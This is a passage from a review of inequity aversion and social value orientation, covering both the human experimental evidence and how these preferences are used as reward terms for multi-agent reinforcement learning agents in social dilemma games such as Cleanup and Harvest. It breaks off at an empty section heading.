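Preferences are hard to infer from behaviour, because selfish people sometimes have good reason to act fairly. Against the responders in this table, a proposer who doesn't mind inequality does best by offering a third of the money. Since 90% of responders accept that offer, the proposer keeps 60% on average. Offering a quarter leaves the proposer only 45% on average, because 40% of responders refuse. When nine proposers compete, fair people act selfishly, because no single proposer can prevent an unequal result and even an inequity-averse one gains by outbidding the rest.

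In the public goods game, contributing a dollar costs 50 cents and reduces inequality by an amount worth at most β, so nobody with a β below 0.5 contributes. Only 40% of the people in the table have a β of 0.5 or more, and in a group of four, one member below that level is enough to make the others stop contributing. The chance that all four members reach it is 2.6%. When players can fine each other, a person with a high α will pay to reduce the earnings of someone who is ahead, and one such person can be enough to make free-riding unprofitable for everyone. Fehr and Schmidt calculated that 61% of random groups of four could sustain full cooperation this way. The fining beam in Cleanup and Harvest gives inequity-averse agents the same opportunity.

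The formula fails in the dictator game, where one player divides the money and the other must accept the split. It predicts that people with β below 0.5 will give nothing and people with β above 0.5 will give half. In one experiment, about 60% gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt accepted that the data refute this prediction, and suggested a penalty that rises faster as a person's lead grows. They kept the linear version because it is simpler, and Hughes and colleagues used it for their agents.

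### Equality, efficiency and the worst-off

Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels published a rival model in 2000. In their model, people compare their share of the total with an equal share, not with what any particular person gets. If three people earn 10, 5 and 0, the one with 5 has exactly a third of the total and loses no utility from inequality. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the same person is 5 behind one player and 5 ahead of the other, which reduces their utility by 2.5α + 2.5β.

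Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel compared the two models in 2004. Their participants chose among three ways of dividing money between three people, and in many of the choices the participant's own payment was the same in every division. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicted the choices better than Bolton and Ockenfels's, but this was apparently because it often favours the poorest person. A mix of selfishness, concern for the total payout and concern for the worst-off explained most of the choices, and both inequality models failed to account for important patterns. Fehr, Michael Naef and Schmidt replied in 2006 that the participants were students of economics and business. In their own experiments, people from other fields cared much less about the total payout.

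In a more direct test published in 2002, Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin had some participants choose between an equal split of 400 each and an outcome that gave them 400 and the other player 750. Anyone with an α above zero should choose the equal split, because the alternative pays them the same and puts them behind. About two-thirds gave the other player 750, and about half still did when it cost them 25.

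Charness and Rabin also pointed out a flaw in the earlier evidence. In an ultimatum game, the responder can reduce inequality only by hurting someone who has just made a poor offer. The responder could therefore reject the offer in retaliation, even without disliking unequal payoffs.

Neither formula that designers have borrowed fits all these results. A weighted sum at 45 degrees explains why someone would give up 25 to give another player 350 more, but no one with a positive weight on the other player's payoff would reject an ultimatum offer. Inequity aversion explains the rejections but not the gifts. Neither formula includes the reason one person has more than another. An inequity-averse agent in Cleanup, for example, receives the same penalty for being ahead in apples whether it has been cleaning or idle. People do consider the reason, and Fehr and Charness's review *Social Preferences*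 (2024) covers how merit and luck affect their views of a distribution.

### The dispute over the parameters

Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used inequity aversion as a case study of what they considered poor scientific practice. They accused Fehr and Schmidt of claiming more than their data supported, and wrote that the pair "feel free to change the parameters of their model" to accommodate new data. Three later papers by Fehr, Schmidt and co-authors on employment-style contracts had used a different distribution, in which 60% of people are selfish and 40% have an α of 2 and a β of 0.6.

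Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that they had used the same simplified distribution in all three contract papers because solving those games with four types of people was too laborious. They also said they had never claimed to estimate the parameters. In their 1999 paper, they had called their comparison across games a "rather crude" first test, and they agreed that many other distributions would fit the ultimatum data equally well.

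The reply answers the charge of refitting the model to each new experiment, but the simplification is a large one. It barely changes the average α (from 0.85 to 0.8), yet it doubles the share of people who don't care about inequality at all. The 1999 results are also sensitive to a less visible assumption. In the table above, the people who most dislike being behind are also the ones who most dislike being ahead. Suppose instead that the two weights were unrelated, with the same share of people at each value. By the method that gives Fehr and Schmidt their 61%, and with a fine costing a fifth of the damage it does, less than a quarter of groups could then sustain cooperation. (This calculation is not in either paper.)

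Binmore and Shaked explain fair behaviour differently. They think people bring social norms from ordinary life into the laboratory, and that the way an experiment is presented triggers one of these norms. People keep following the norm if it leads to an equilibrium of the game, and learn to abandon it otherwise. In their rejoinder, they point to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which somewhat less than half of inexperienced players defect but around 90% do so after about ten trials.

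Inequity aversion can explain the same decline without any change in preferences. A few selfish players are enough to make cooperation a losing choice for everyone else, so fair-minded people stop cooperating once they learn that some players are selfish. Fehr and Schmidt object that a theory of norms can explain any result unless it specifies in advance which norm applies. In *Blaming the Messenger*, Eckel and Gintis (2009) also defended the evidence that people care about others. By then Binmore and Shaked accepted that social preferences exist, so the dispute was about what form those preferences take and how well the evidence supports that form.

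### How much the estimates vary

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, gathered 289 estimates of α and β from 40 articles. Their weighted averages are 0.47 for α (with a 95% probability of lying between 0.30 and 0.64) and 0.33 for β (between 0.27 and 0.40). The average β is close to what Fehr and Schmidt assumed, but the average α is little more than half of what they assumed.

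The estimates behind these averages vary widely. About 40% of the estimates of α are zero or negative, meaning that participants either didn't mind being behind or preferred the other person to have more. α is larger than β in only 57 of the 140 studies or groups with estimates of both, although Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead. The two weights are uncorrelated across these pairs, but each pair summarises a group of participants, so the weights could still be correlated across individuals. When Nunnari and Pozzi corrected for possible publication bias, α fell to 0.34 and β rose to 0.40, although they found no compelling evidence of such bias.

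Estimates of α are higher when people play against each other than when they choose between distributions, while estimates of β are lower. We would expect this if α partly measures retaliation. Participants from southern Europe disliked being ahead more than those from northern Europe or the United States did.

Agents with these average weights would not necessarily behave like average people. People in these experiments compare final payments, whereas agents receive a penalty at every step until their reward traces are equal. The β of 0.05 that Hughes and colleagues used is therefore a stronger preference than a comparison with the human average of 0.33 suggests.

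Children differ across societies mainly in their dislike of getting more than another child. In 2015, Peter Blake, Katherine McAuliffe and colleagues published a study of 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair could accept or reject a division of sweets, and if that child rejected it, neither got any. By middle childhood, children in all seven societies were rejecting divisions that gave the other child more. Children came to reject divisions that gave themselves more only in Canada, Uganda and the United States, and at a later age.

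This result suggests that upbringing influences β more than α. It doesn't show where either comes from, since a preference found in all seven societies could be inherited or taught in all seven. β, the less universal of the two, is the weight that makes cooperating with a cooperator worthwhile in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Measuring social value orientation

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer proposed an "altruism scale", which measured how much weight people give to someone else's welfare relative to their own. But people can make the same choice in a game for different reasons. A player might cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma to help the other player or because they expect cooperation in return. In 1968 David Messick and Charles McClintock separated these motives by having people choose between pairs of payments, one to themselves and one to someone else, so that the other person's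 expected behaviour didn't matter. In 1973 Donald Griesinger and James Livingston put such choices on a graph, with a person's own payment on one axis and the other person's on the second. A preference is then a direction on the graph, and designers of learning agents now set its angle.

The slider measure, which Ryan Murphy, Kurt Ackermann and Michel Handgraaf introduced in 2011, uses six main questions. In each, people choose from a range of divisions, for example from 85 for each person to 85 for themselves and 15 for the other. The researchers average the payments to each person, subtract 50 from both averages, and compute the angle from the two results. They classify people as altruistic above about 57 degrees, prosocial between 22 and 57, individualistic between −12 and 22, and competitive below −12.

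These angles aren't directly comparable with those in the machine experiments. If a person chooses 100 for themselves and 50 for the other, subtracting 50 from each amount gives an angle of 0 degrees, which is purely selfish. McKee and colleagues' formula, which uses the ratio of the raw rewards, would give 26.6 degrees. The human scale also extends below zero to include people who will accept less for themselves to make others worse off, while designers usually restrict agents to the range from 0 to 90 degrees.

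The six main questions also don't distinguish people who want a large total from people who want an equal split. Murphy and colleagues added nine more questions to separate the two. The weighted-sum and target-angle versions used for agents differ in the same way.

Social value orientation predicts cooperation only moderately well. Daniel Balliet, Craig Parks and Jeff Joireman combined 82 results in 2009 and found an average correlation of 0.30, which corresponds to about 9% of the variation in cooperation between people. The correlation was weaker when cooperating cost participants real money, at 0.23 in studies that paid them according to their choices and 0.39 in studies that didn't. A learning agent's orientation angle is part of the reward that training maximises, so it influences the agent's behaviour more directly than a questionnaire score influences a person's.

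### Fitting agents' rewards to people

Some researchers compare agents with people directly or try to derive agents' rewards from data. In *Reinforcement Learning, Social Value Orientation, and Decision Making*, people and learning agents played a repeated trust game against the same software opponents. The agents reproduced several features of human play, including a tendency to defect once the opponent could no longer reciprocate. Agents with added reward terms for altruism and inequality aversion differed from selfish agents in much the same way that prosocial people differed from selfish people.

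When agents with prosocial reward terms behave like human subjects, the match is evidence about how people make decisions. It isn't evidence that the agents discovered fairness, because researchers put those terms in their rewards. It also doesn't show that the preference is good to have. Some people will pay to make others poorer, and an agent that imitated them accurately would do the same.

An agent's preferences are hard to infer from its behaviour because different motives can lead to the same action. An agent that cleans the river in Cleanup might care about the others or might expect to eat the apples later. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that each agent maximises its own reward plus λ times the average reward of the others, where λ is its level of altruism. They prove that observing agents in a single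 group generally leaves their rewards ambiguous, but observing each agent in two sufficiently different groups can reveal both λ and the agent's own reward. This works because an agent's own reward stays the same when its partners change, while the effect of its altruism depends on the new partners' rewards.

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested their method in a simulated kitchen where three slightly hostile cooks worked in pairs. It estimated altruism with an error of 0.008, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. The error was 0.076 when the method had data from only one pair. They then used the inferred rewards to build new partners with any chosen level of altruism. A competing method failed to separate altruism from the cooks' own goals, and making its partners more "altruistic" sometimes left the cooks worse off.

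These tests used only simulated agents, each with a fixed λ. But an inequity-averse person favours others when ahead and works against them when behind, so the method could give the same person a positive λ in one game and a negative λ in another.

Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, used human data to set the strength of a penalty for agents whose gambles hurt a partner. The data came from a brain-imaging study in which 40 people chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes on behalf of a partner as well, and regularly rated their happiness from 0 to 100. Mehta and Shah compared how much participants' happiness fell after a partner's bad outcome when the participant was responsible and when the partner was. They used the difference, 1.118, as the penalty's weight. With this weight, the agents chose the safe option 46% of the time, compared with 48% for people.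 They chose it 40% of the time with a weight of 1 and 10% of the time with no penalty.

The weight comes entirely from the happiness ratings, not the brain scans, although the paper's title calls the reward "neurally grounded". Its standard error is 7.39, so large that the data are compatible with no guilt at all. The units also don't match, because the weight is measured in happiness points per bad outcome but the penalty multiplies it by the size of the partner's loss. If participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have produced a weight of about 0.11. The close match is based on one training run per weight and a single percentage that an agent choosing at random could also reproduce.

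*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct comparison with the machine experiments. In the study, 120 people played Cleanup in groups of five. In half the episodes, players had different colours and could see how much everyone had recently cleaned. In the other half, the other players all looked alike and each player saw only their own cleaning record. People cleaned much more and earned more when they could identify one another. They also tended to take turns at the river, and groups that took turns more did better.

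The researchers then trained agents with a reward for reputation. It has the same form as inequity aversion but compares how much each agent has cleaned instead of how much it has earned. Agents lose reward for cleaning less than the group average and lose much less for cleaning more. Like the people, the agents cleaned more and took turns more when they could identify one another. Hughes and colleagues argue that earlier models using inequity aversion or social value orientation would not predict this effect, because those preferences depend on how rewards are distributed and not on who receives them.

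The argument is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by training those agents in both conditions. People never saw a display of the other players' earnings, so anonymity may have made it harder for them to notice inequality as well as to track reputations. Cooperation among the anonymous agents also dropped partly because the researchers added heavy noise to the information about who had cleaned, which the reputation reward depends on.

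The reputation reward specifies more of the solution than inequity aversion does. An inequity-averse agent has to learn that cleaning the river helps, while a reputation-seeking agent has a reward that measures cleaning directly. The researchers acknowledge that their model requires everyone to know in advance that cleaning is expected. The reward encourages agents to clean equal amounts, but it doesn't specify how to arrange this. The agents learned to take turns, though they could have divided the river into territories.

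## Experiments with inequity-averse agents

In 2018 Hughes and colleagues added inequity aversion to the rewards of agents in Cleanup and Harvest, and these groups did better than selfish learners in both games. But each half of the formula worked well in only one game, and in Harvest the groups lost a lot of reward to fines. Later researchers have mostly used inequity-averse agents as a comparison for newer methods, and in those experiments the agents often do little better than selfish ones.

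### Earlier fair agents

Programmers had already used the inequity-aversion formula in games where agents pick an option and immediately receive a payoff. In 2002 Verbeeck, Parent and Nowé applied it to load balancing, which means spreading work over several machines. They called their agents Homo egualis, a name economists use for a person who dislikes inequality. De Jong and Tuyls continued this work in *Human-inspired computational fairness* (2011).

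*Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game* (2014) describes Homo egualis agents that played the ultimatum game and a bargaining game. Each agent was a learning automaton, a simple learner that shifts towards choices that have earned high rewards, and the Homo egualis formula set the minimum amount it sought. A 2011 foraging game by Sequeira and colleagues was closer to Harvest. Its rewards were designed to punish agents for eating more than their fair share, according to *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018).

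### The 2018 experiments

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with the algorithm A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). An A3C agent has a neural network that produces both a policy and an estimate of the reward still to come. When an action turns out better than the estimate, training makes that action more likely. Each agent learned from the experience of 24 copies of itself playing separate games in parallel.

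The researchers tested the formula's two penalties separately. They describe the penalty for being ahead (β) as a simple model of guilt and the penalty for being behind (α) as a simple model of envy. These names don't imply that the agents feel anything.

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| **Guilt term** | Large improvement when all five agents have it | Small improvement when all five agents have it |
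| **Envy term** | No improvement | Large improvement, even when only one agent has it |

The weights of 5 for α and 0.05 for β came from a parameter sweep, although a designer who wanted kind agents might have started with a large β. Mehta and Shah observe that researchers usually justify the form of a social reward carefully and then find its size by sweeping. The 2018 results therefore describe preferences that the researchers selected because groups of agents with those preferences did well.

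### Guilt in Cleanup

Suppose one agent in Cleanup has just eaten several apples and the others have eaten none. Its penalty would fade if it waited, but cleaning the river closes the gap faster, because the other agents' traces rise when they eat the new apples. Hughes and colleagues argue that agents quickly learn to do this by trial and error.

The guilt penalty is zero for an agent that has less reward than every other agent, so it can't keep such an agent at the river. The two agents that did most of the cleaning presumably ate enough between trips to get ahead of someone occasionally.

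The envy term did not help in Cleanup. An agent that is behind can fine one that is eating, but the fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive to either of them.

### Envy in Harvest

Agents cooperate in Harvest by leaving some apples unpicked, but the guilt term gives them little information about which ones to leave. An agent that is ahead receives the same penalty whether it picks from a dense patch that will regrow or takes the last apple in a sparse one. Who is ahead also depends on the apples' locations, which change quickly.

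The envy term affects behavior through the fining beam. An agent with an α of 5 that is level with three rivals and behind a fourth gains by fining the fourth once that rival is slightly more than three apples ahead. (This calculation is not in the paper. Firing costs 1, which puts the agent one apple behind each of the other three, so the fourth rival's lead must outweigh those three gaps.) Fines therefore tend to hit whichever agent has eaten the most in the recent past. In Harvest, that is often an agent stripping a patch, which is then fined while it is doing the damage.

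One agent with the envy term was enough to make a group of five harvest sustainably. The term gave that agent a reason to fine the other four, which were selfish learners trained only on the game's own rewards. They learned restraint because the fines made it more rewarding than overharvesting.

Under this enforcement, the group must harvest 51 extra apples to make up for each hit. Hughes and colleagues call the cooperation in Harvest "grossly inefficient" and compare it with human experiments in which punishment also uses up much of what cooperation produces. In Cleanup, the groups with the guilt term had no such losses.

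### How many agents need the term

In a supplement to the paper, Hughes and colleagues use a simple model to explain when each term can work. Over a short stretch of play in a large group, every cooperator earns c and every defector earns a larger amount, d. If x of the N players cooperate, the guilt term reduces a defector's payoff to

d − β(d − c)x/N

because a defector is ahead only of the cooperators. Cooperating is better than defecting when βx/N is above 1. A β of 0.05 could never meet this condition in a single round. With a trace decay of 0.975, however, the penalties add up to about 40 times as much, for an effective β of about 2. On this estimate, which is not in the paper, more than half the group must already be cooperating before the guilt term makes cooperation worthwhile. Hughes and colleagues argue that the first behaviour agents learn in Cleanup produces several cooperators,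 while in Harvest it is defection.

With the envy term, the motive to fine depends on how far cooperators are below the group's average, which is (d − c)(1 − x/N). This gap is widest when almost everyone defects, so fining can begin in a group of defectors, as in Harvest. The motive weakens as cooperation spreads, so the model predicts that some defection will remain.

The envy part of the model assumes that fines fall mainly on defectors. Hughes and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. An agent that avoids an enforcer in Harvest may be cooperating just by staying away, and enforcers have reason not to fine each other because the target may retaliate. The model also assumes that payoffs change linearly as more players cooperate, which puzzled one conference reviewer of Hughes and colleagues' paper.

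### The delay test

Hughes and colleagues also trained agents with a delayed inequity penalty. The delay stopped the guilt term from helping in Cleanup and the envy term from helping in Harvest. They conclude that inequity aversion improves credit assignment because the penalty normally comes long before the harm that overeating or neglecting the river eventually causes. Another conference version of the work, by Duéñez-Guzmán, Hughes and colleagues (2018), is titled *Inequity aversion improves credit assignment in intertemporal social dilemmas*.

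The test shows that timing matters. A delay has little effect on the total penalty for an unequal episode, so if only the total counted, a late penalty would work nearly as well as a prompt one. But a plain reward for good behaviour would fail the same test. If a designer rewarded agents for every piece of waste they cleaned, but did so 300 steps late, they would probably not learn to clean, because the delay would create its own credit assignment problem. The test therefore can't establish whether the inequity term is an early sign of long-term harm or a reward for fairness.

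In Cleanup, free riding doesn't hurt the free rider as long as enough others clean, so a warning about its own future rewards would give a selfish agent no reason to stop. The guilt term gives it a reason by lowering its reward when the others earn less than it does. This suggests that the guilt term works at least partly by changing the agent's incentives, not only by warning it of later losses.

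The other reason comes from three small games in the supplement, based on the dictator game. Two agents are in separate rooms, and one of them has a button:

| Game | Effect of the button | Agents that pressed it |
|---|---|---|
| Dictate apples | Sends the agent's own uneaten apples to the other room | Those with the guilt term |
| Give apples | Creates apples for a poorer neighbour at no cost | Those with the guilt term |
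| Take apples | Removes a richer neighbour's uneaten apples | Those with the envy term |

Selfish learners had no reason to press any of the buttons, and in training they didn't. The inequity-averse agents pressed them because the added reward term made it worthwhile. None of these games involves delayed harm, so the term could not have worked as an early signal of it.

The warning explanation fits Harvest better, because an agent that strips a patch also reduces its own later harvest. A potential-based version of the inequity term could help separate the explanations, but Hughes and colleagues did not try one.

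### Limits of the method

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that agents with the guilt term are "quite exploitable", so nearly the whole group needs the term. The designer therefore also has to choose the mix of agents, which matters most in games that treat players unequally. The agents also respond to past rewards instead of predicted ones, a known weakness in highly random games.

One reviewer asked why a designer would give the guilt term to an agent that must interact with agents the designer doesn't control. The reviewer also wanted to see what each type of agent earns in mixed groups, because evolution would favour the type that earns more. Another reviewer thought the results looked cherry-picked, but changed the paper's score after agreeing that the method could apply to many problems. Later studies took up some of these issues. Wang and colleagues let evolution set the weights,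 Demir and colleagues tested agents in unequal positions, and Mohamed and colleagues hid the other agents' rewards.

### Inequity aversion as a baseline

Jaques and colleagues compared inequity aversion with a reward for social influence, which pays an agent when its actions change what other agents do. Unlike inequity aversion, it doesn't require agents to see one another's rewards. They tested three versions and reported the following collective returns:

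| Added reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| None (selfish A3C) | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic version | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a learned model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

No version of the influence reward beat inequity aversion in both games. The comparison is indirect, because the figures for inequity aversion come from the 2018 paper and the others from new training runs.

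The Harvest figures leave out runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. The group's total is higher there because fewer agents deplete the supply. Jaques and colleagues discarded these runs and write that Hughes and colleagues had done the same. This avoids counting a failure to learn as cooperation, but the averages then describe only groups in which every agent learned to collect apples.

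Wei and colleagues trained pairs of inequity-averse agents and compared them with agents that used the researchers' own formula combining altruism and fairness. In the normal version of Cleanup, both agents became regular cleaners in 3 of 10 runs with inequity aversion and 6 of 10 with the combined formula. In a harder version, where the cleaning beam failed half the time, the counts were 2 and 9. Two selfish learners never shared the work in either version; one always did the cleaning.

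In the harder version, inequity aversion raised the equality score from 0.34 to 0.60, on a variant of the formula that ranges from 0 to 1 for two agents. But inequity-averse pairs cleaned no more than selfish pairs, and their collective return was only slightly higher, at 0.14 per step against 0.12. Wei and colleagues conclude that inequity aversion mainly led the free rider to leave some apples for the cleaner. This differs from the 2018 result, where the guilt term increased cleaning. In Harvest, the inequity-averse pair earned 0.43 per step, less than the selfish pair's 0.49, though each figure comes from a single random seed.

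These results are evidence against the idea that inequity aversion reliably produces cooperation, but they are not a close replication. The groups had two agents instead of five and used a different learning algorithm. Wei and colleagues also describe a sweep over the weights in their own formula, but they don't describe one over α and β.

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, tested agents that give part of their reward to others who have helped them. Although inequity-averse agents could see everyone's rewards, they did not achieve a higher collective return than these gift-giving agents in any of four social dilemmas. But the study's Cleanup game had no fining beam, so agents with the envy term could not punish free riders in that game.

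The gift-giving groups in Cleanup had an equality score of about 0.80. In the run that Kong and colleagues examined in detail, one of the four agents did all the cleaning and earned nothing from the game itself. A group of four in which one member earns nothing can score at most 0.75, so the 0.80 must include gifts. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, object to counting gifts and measure fairness only by the rewards from the game.

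### Fairness in the gradient update

Kim and Sycara build fairness into the learning rule rather than the agents' rewards. Each agent estimates its own expected return and the group's average. For each estimate, it computes a gradient, the direction in which to adjust its policy to increase that quantity fastest. If the two gradients don't conflict, the agent follows a weighted mix of them. If they do, it follows the gradient of whichever quantity is lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other.

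Suppose a policy has two adjustable numbers, and the gradients are (2, −1) for the agent's own return and (0, 1) for the group's. They conflict over the second number, which the agent's gradient would lower and the group's would raise. If the agent earns less than the average, it moves along (2, 0), which increases its own return and leaves the group's unchanged. If it earns more than the average, it moves along (0.4, 0.8), which increases the group's return and leaves its own unchanged.

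Kim and Sycara prove that sufficiently small steps of this kind never reduce either quantity. They also prove that all agents' returns converge to the group's average if conflicts keep recurring, though they concede that this condition may fail in practice. The proofs also assume that each agent's return depends only on its own policy, although the other agents are learning at the same time.

They tested the method in Cleanup and Harvest with four agents, some of which always started closer to the apples. They also used a two-player game called Unfair Coins, in which each player has its own colour of coin but 15 out of 16 coins are green. Taking a coin of the other player's colour earns 1 and costs that player 2. Their results, converted here from Gini coefficients to equality scores, are averages over four runs:

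| Training method | Unfair Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Group reward only | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Conflict-aware gradients | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

In Harvest, the inequity-averse agents had slightly more equal rewards than agents trained with any other method, but they earned little. In Cleanup, they failed to learn to cooperate, and their rewards were about as unequal as those of selfish learners. Cleanup groups trained with conflict-aware gradients earned about as much on average as groups trained on the group reward, and their least successful agent did better than under any other method.

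The designer still has to build fairness into the agents. Under the update rule, an agent whose return is below average is trained to improve its own return, and one whose return is above average is trained to improve the group's. Kim and Sycara also chose a different weight on the group's return for each game (0.5 in Unfair Coins, 0.7 in Cleanup and 0.8 in Harvest), and this weight affected how well the agents did.

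The comparison may understate what inequity aversion can do, because the formula Kim and Sycara give for it compares rewards directly, without the reward traces that Hughes and colleagues introduced.

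## Experiments with social value orientation and other moral rewards

Inequity aversion always favours equal rewards, whereas social value orientation lets a designer set how much an agent should earn relative to others. Groups of strongly altruistic agents have produced far more than selfish learners, but in some cases most of the group ended up with very little. Other researchers have replaced the game's payoffs with rewards based on moral theories. The outcome of these experiments depends on both the theory and the formula used to express it.

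### Uniform and mixed populations

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in HarvestPatch and Cleanup, using the form of social value orientation that penalises an agent for its distance from a target angle. Each episode had five agents drawn at random from the population, so an agent's partners varied between episodes.

For each game they trained 12 uniform populations, four in which every agent had a target of 0 degrees, four at 45 and four at 90. They also trained 80 mixed populations, in which the agents' targets varied around an average of 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees, with a standard deviation between 5.6 and 11.3 degrees.

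| Population | HarvestPatch: collective return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, average 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
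| Mixed, average 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

Uniform altruists had the highest collective return in HarvestPatch. In Cleanup, the mixed populations averaging 75 degrees earned more than three times as much as the altruists. (The equality scores in Cleanup mean little for the populations that earned close to nothing.)

Agents with a 45-degree target did little better than selfish ones. In HarvestPatch their rewards were the most equal, but they earned only 13% more than selfish agents, and in Cleanup they produced almost nothing. We would expect this from the formula, since a 45-degree target rewards equality no matter how little there is to share.

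McKee and colleagues chose the weight w, which sets the strength of the preference, by running a parameter sweep on uniform populations of 20 altruists. They kept the value that gave the highest collective return in each game and then used it for every other population. Populations at other angles might have done better with a different weight.

### Why altruists became unequal

The altruists' low equality surprised the researchers. A population of 30 would have an equality score of 0.29 if about nine agents split all the reward evenly and the other 21 got nothing.

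A whole group can't meet a 90-degree target at once, because each agent would have to earn nothing while others ate the apples. If all five agents in a group earn the same, each is 45 degrees from its target. If one agent takes everything, the other four meet their target exactly and only the fifth misses it, by 90 degrees, so the average distance falls to 18. With a target of 60 degrees, by contrast, the average distance is 15 degrees under equality and 36 when one agent takes everything. The two arrangements break even at a target of about 73 degrees. (These figures follow from the formula but are not in the paper.)

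The formula also suggests why the agent that eats would keep eating. When it has all the reward, its angle is already 0 and can't fall further, so each additional apple earns it a full point without increasing the penalty. An agent that has earned nothing moves away from its target angle if it eats even one apple. McKee and colleagues found that agents specialised in this way, with some collecting the game's rewards and most collecting the intrinsic reward.

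In HarvestPatch, this arrangement accounts for part of the altruists' high collective return, because agents that refuse apples leave more to regrow.

McKee and colleagues therefore compared the populations again by median return, the return of the middle-ranked agent. In HarvestPatch, the median was 27.8 for mixed populations and 15.8 for uniform ones. In Cleanup, it was 14.4 for mixed populations and 4.2 for uniform ones. Among the mixed populations, those with high average angles did best.

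The figure of 15.8 pools all three kinds of uniform population, which hides how little the typical altruist earned. In HarvestPatch, rewards were nearly equal within the selfish and 45-degree populations, so their medians must have been close to their averages of about 20 and 22 per agent. For the pooled figure to be 15.8, the median altruist must have earned only about 6, although the average altruist earned 52. This rough estimate treats collective return as a total over all 30 agents, the only reading that fits the medians. The altruistic population therefore appears to have had the lowest median return in HarvestPatch, despite having the highest collective return.

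McKee and colleagues attribute the mixed populations' better medians to their diversity, but the experiment doesn't isolate diversity. They trained no uniform populations at 60 or 75 degrees, so the mixed populations that did best also had a different average angle from any uniform one. Mixed and uniform populations can be compared at the same average only at 45 degrees. At that angle, the mixed populations earned somewhat more in HarvestPatch, though their results varied a lot, and both kinds failed in Cleanup. The pooled comparison in Cleanup also puts the uniform populations at a disadvantage, since two-thirds of them had targets at which nobody learned to clean.

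A more direct test is whether mixed populations did better when their angles varied more. In HarvestPatch, greater variation was associated with a slightly higher median when the average angle was high. Cleanup showed no significant effect of this kind.

### What the altruistic agents learned to do

The researchers then observed one successful mixed population in each game for 100 episodes. Both populations had an average target of 75 degrees. Agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a clump uneaten, and they cleaned more of the river. They came closer to their targets than agents with lower targets would have, but overall they acted slightly more selfishly than their targets specified.

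The agents also learned behaviors that the reward doesn't specify, working out for themselves how to produce the kind of split that the designer's chosen angle rewards. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets kept further away from others, which spread the harvesting over more clumps. In Cleanup, they tended to leave for the river while apples were still in view, so the orchard didn't run bare before anyone started cleaning.

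### Other games, and selfish partners

Madhushani, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, tested other kinds of game, including three in which two players walk around a map collecting green resources, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one player hits the other with a beam, both receive payoffs from a two-by-two table according to the mix of colours they are carrying. The three games used the payoff tables of Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the last with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

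The researchers used the weighted-sum form of social value orientation and trained four agents together, with angles of −15, 0, 60 and 75 degrees. In all three games, agents with higher angles carried a larger share of green. Four selfish agents trained the same way learned similar policies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents with a social preference learned either to cooperate or to defect regardless of what their partner did, as the weighted sum predicts for these angles.

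The pattern was similar in the five-player game Externality Mushrooms, which also has blue mushrooms that reward everyone except the eater, and orange ones that reduce the eater's reward by 0.1 and destroy red mushrooms. Agents at low or negative angles ate red mushrooms and even some orange ones, while those at high angles ate more green and blue ones.

Madhushani and colleagues then froze these agents and trained a new selfish learner against them. Its behaviour depended on the game:

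| Game | Selfish learner trained with selfish partners | Selfish learner trained with varied partners |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | Always defects | Cooperates with cooperators, defects against defectors |
| Chicken | Mixes both, without regard to the partner | Cooperates with defectors, defects against cooperators |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Always defects | Always defects |

In the Stag Hunt, meeting some altruistic partners was enough for a selfish learner to discover that cooperation can increase its reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it found only that altruists are easy to exploit. None of its partners punished defection, so it had nothing to gain by cooperating.

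This hurt the learner when it later met strangers, some of whom did retaliate. On a scale where the best agent in each test gets 1 and the worst gets 0, learners trained with varied partners scored 0.74 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, against 0.78 for those trained with selfish partners. They also did worse in Chicken (0.70 against 0.75) and only slightly better in the Stag Hunt (0.88 against 0.86). With three training runs per condition, these small differences are weak evidence either way.

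### How people judge the agents

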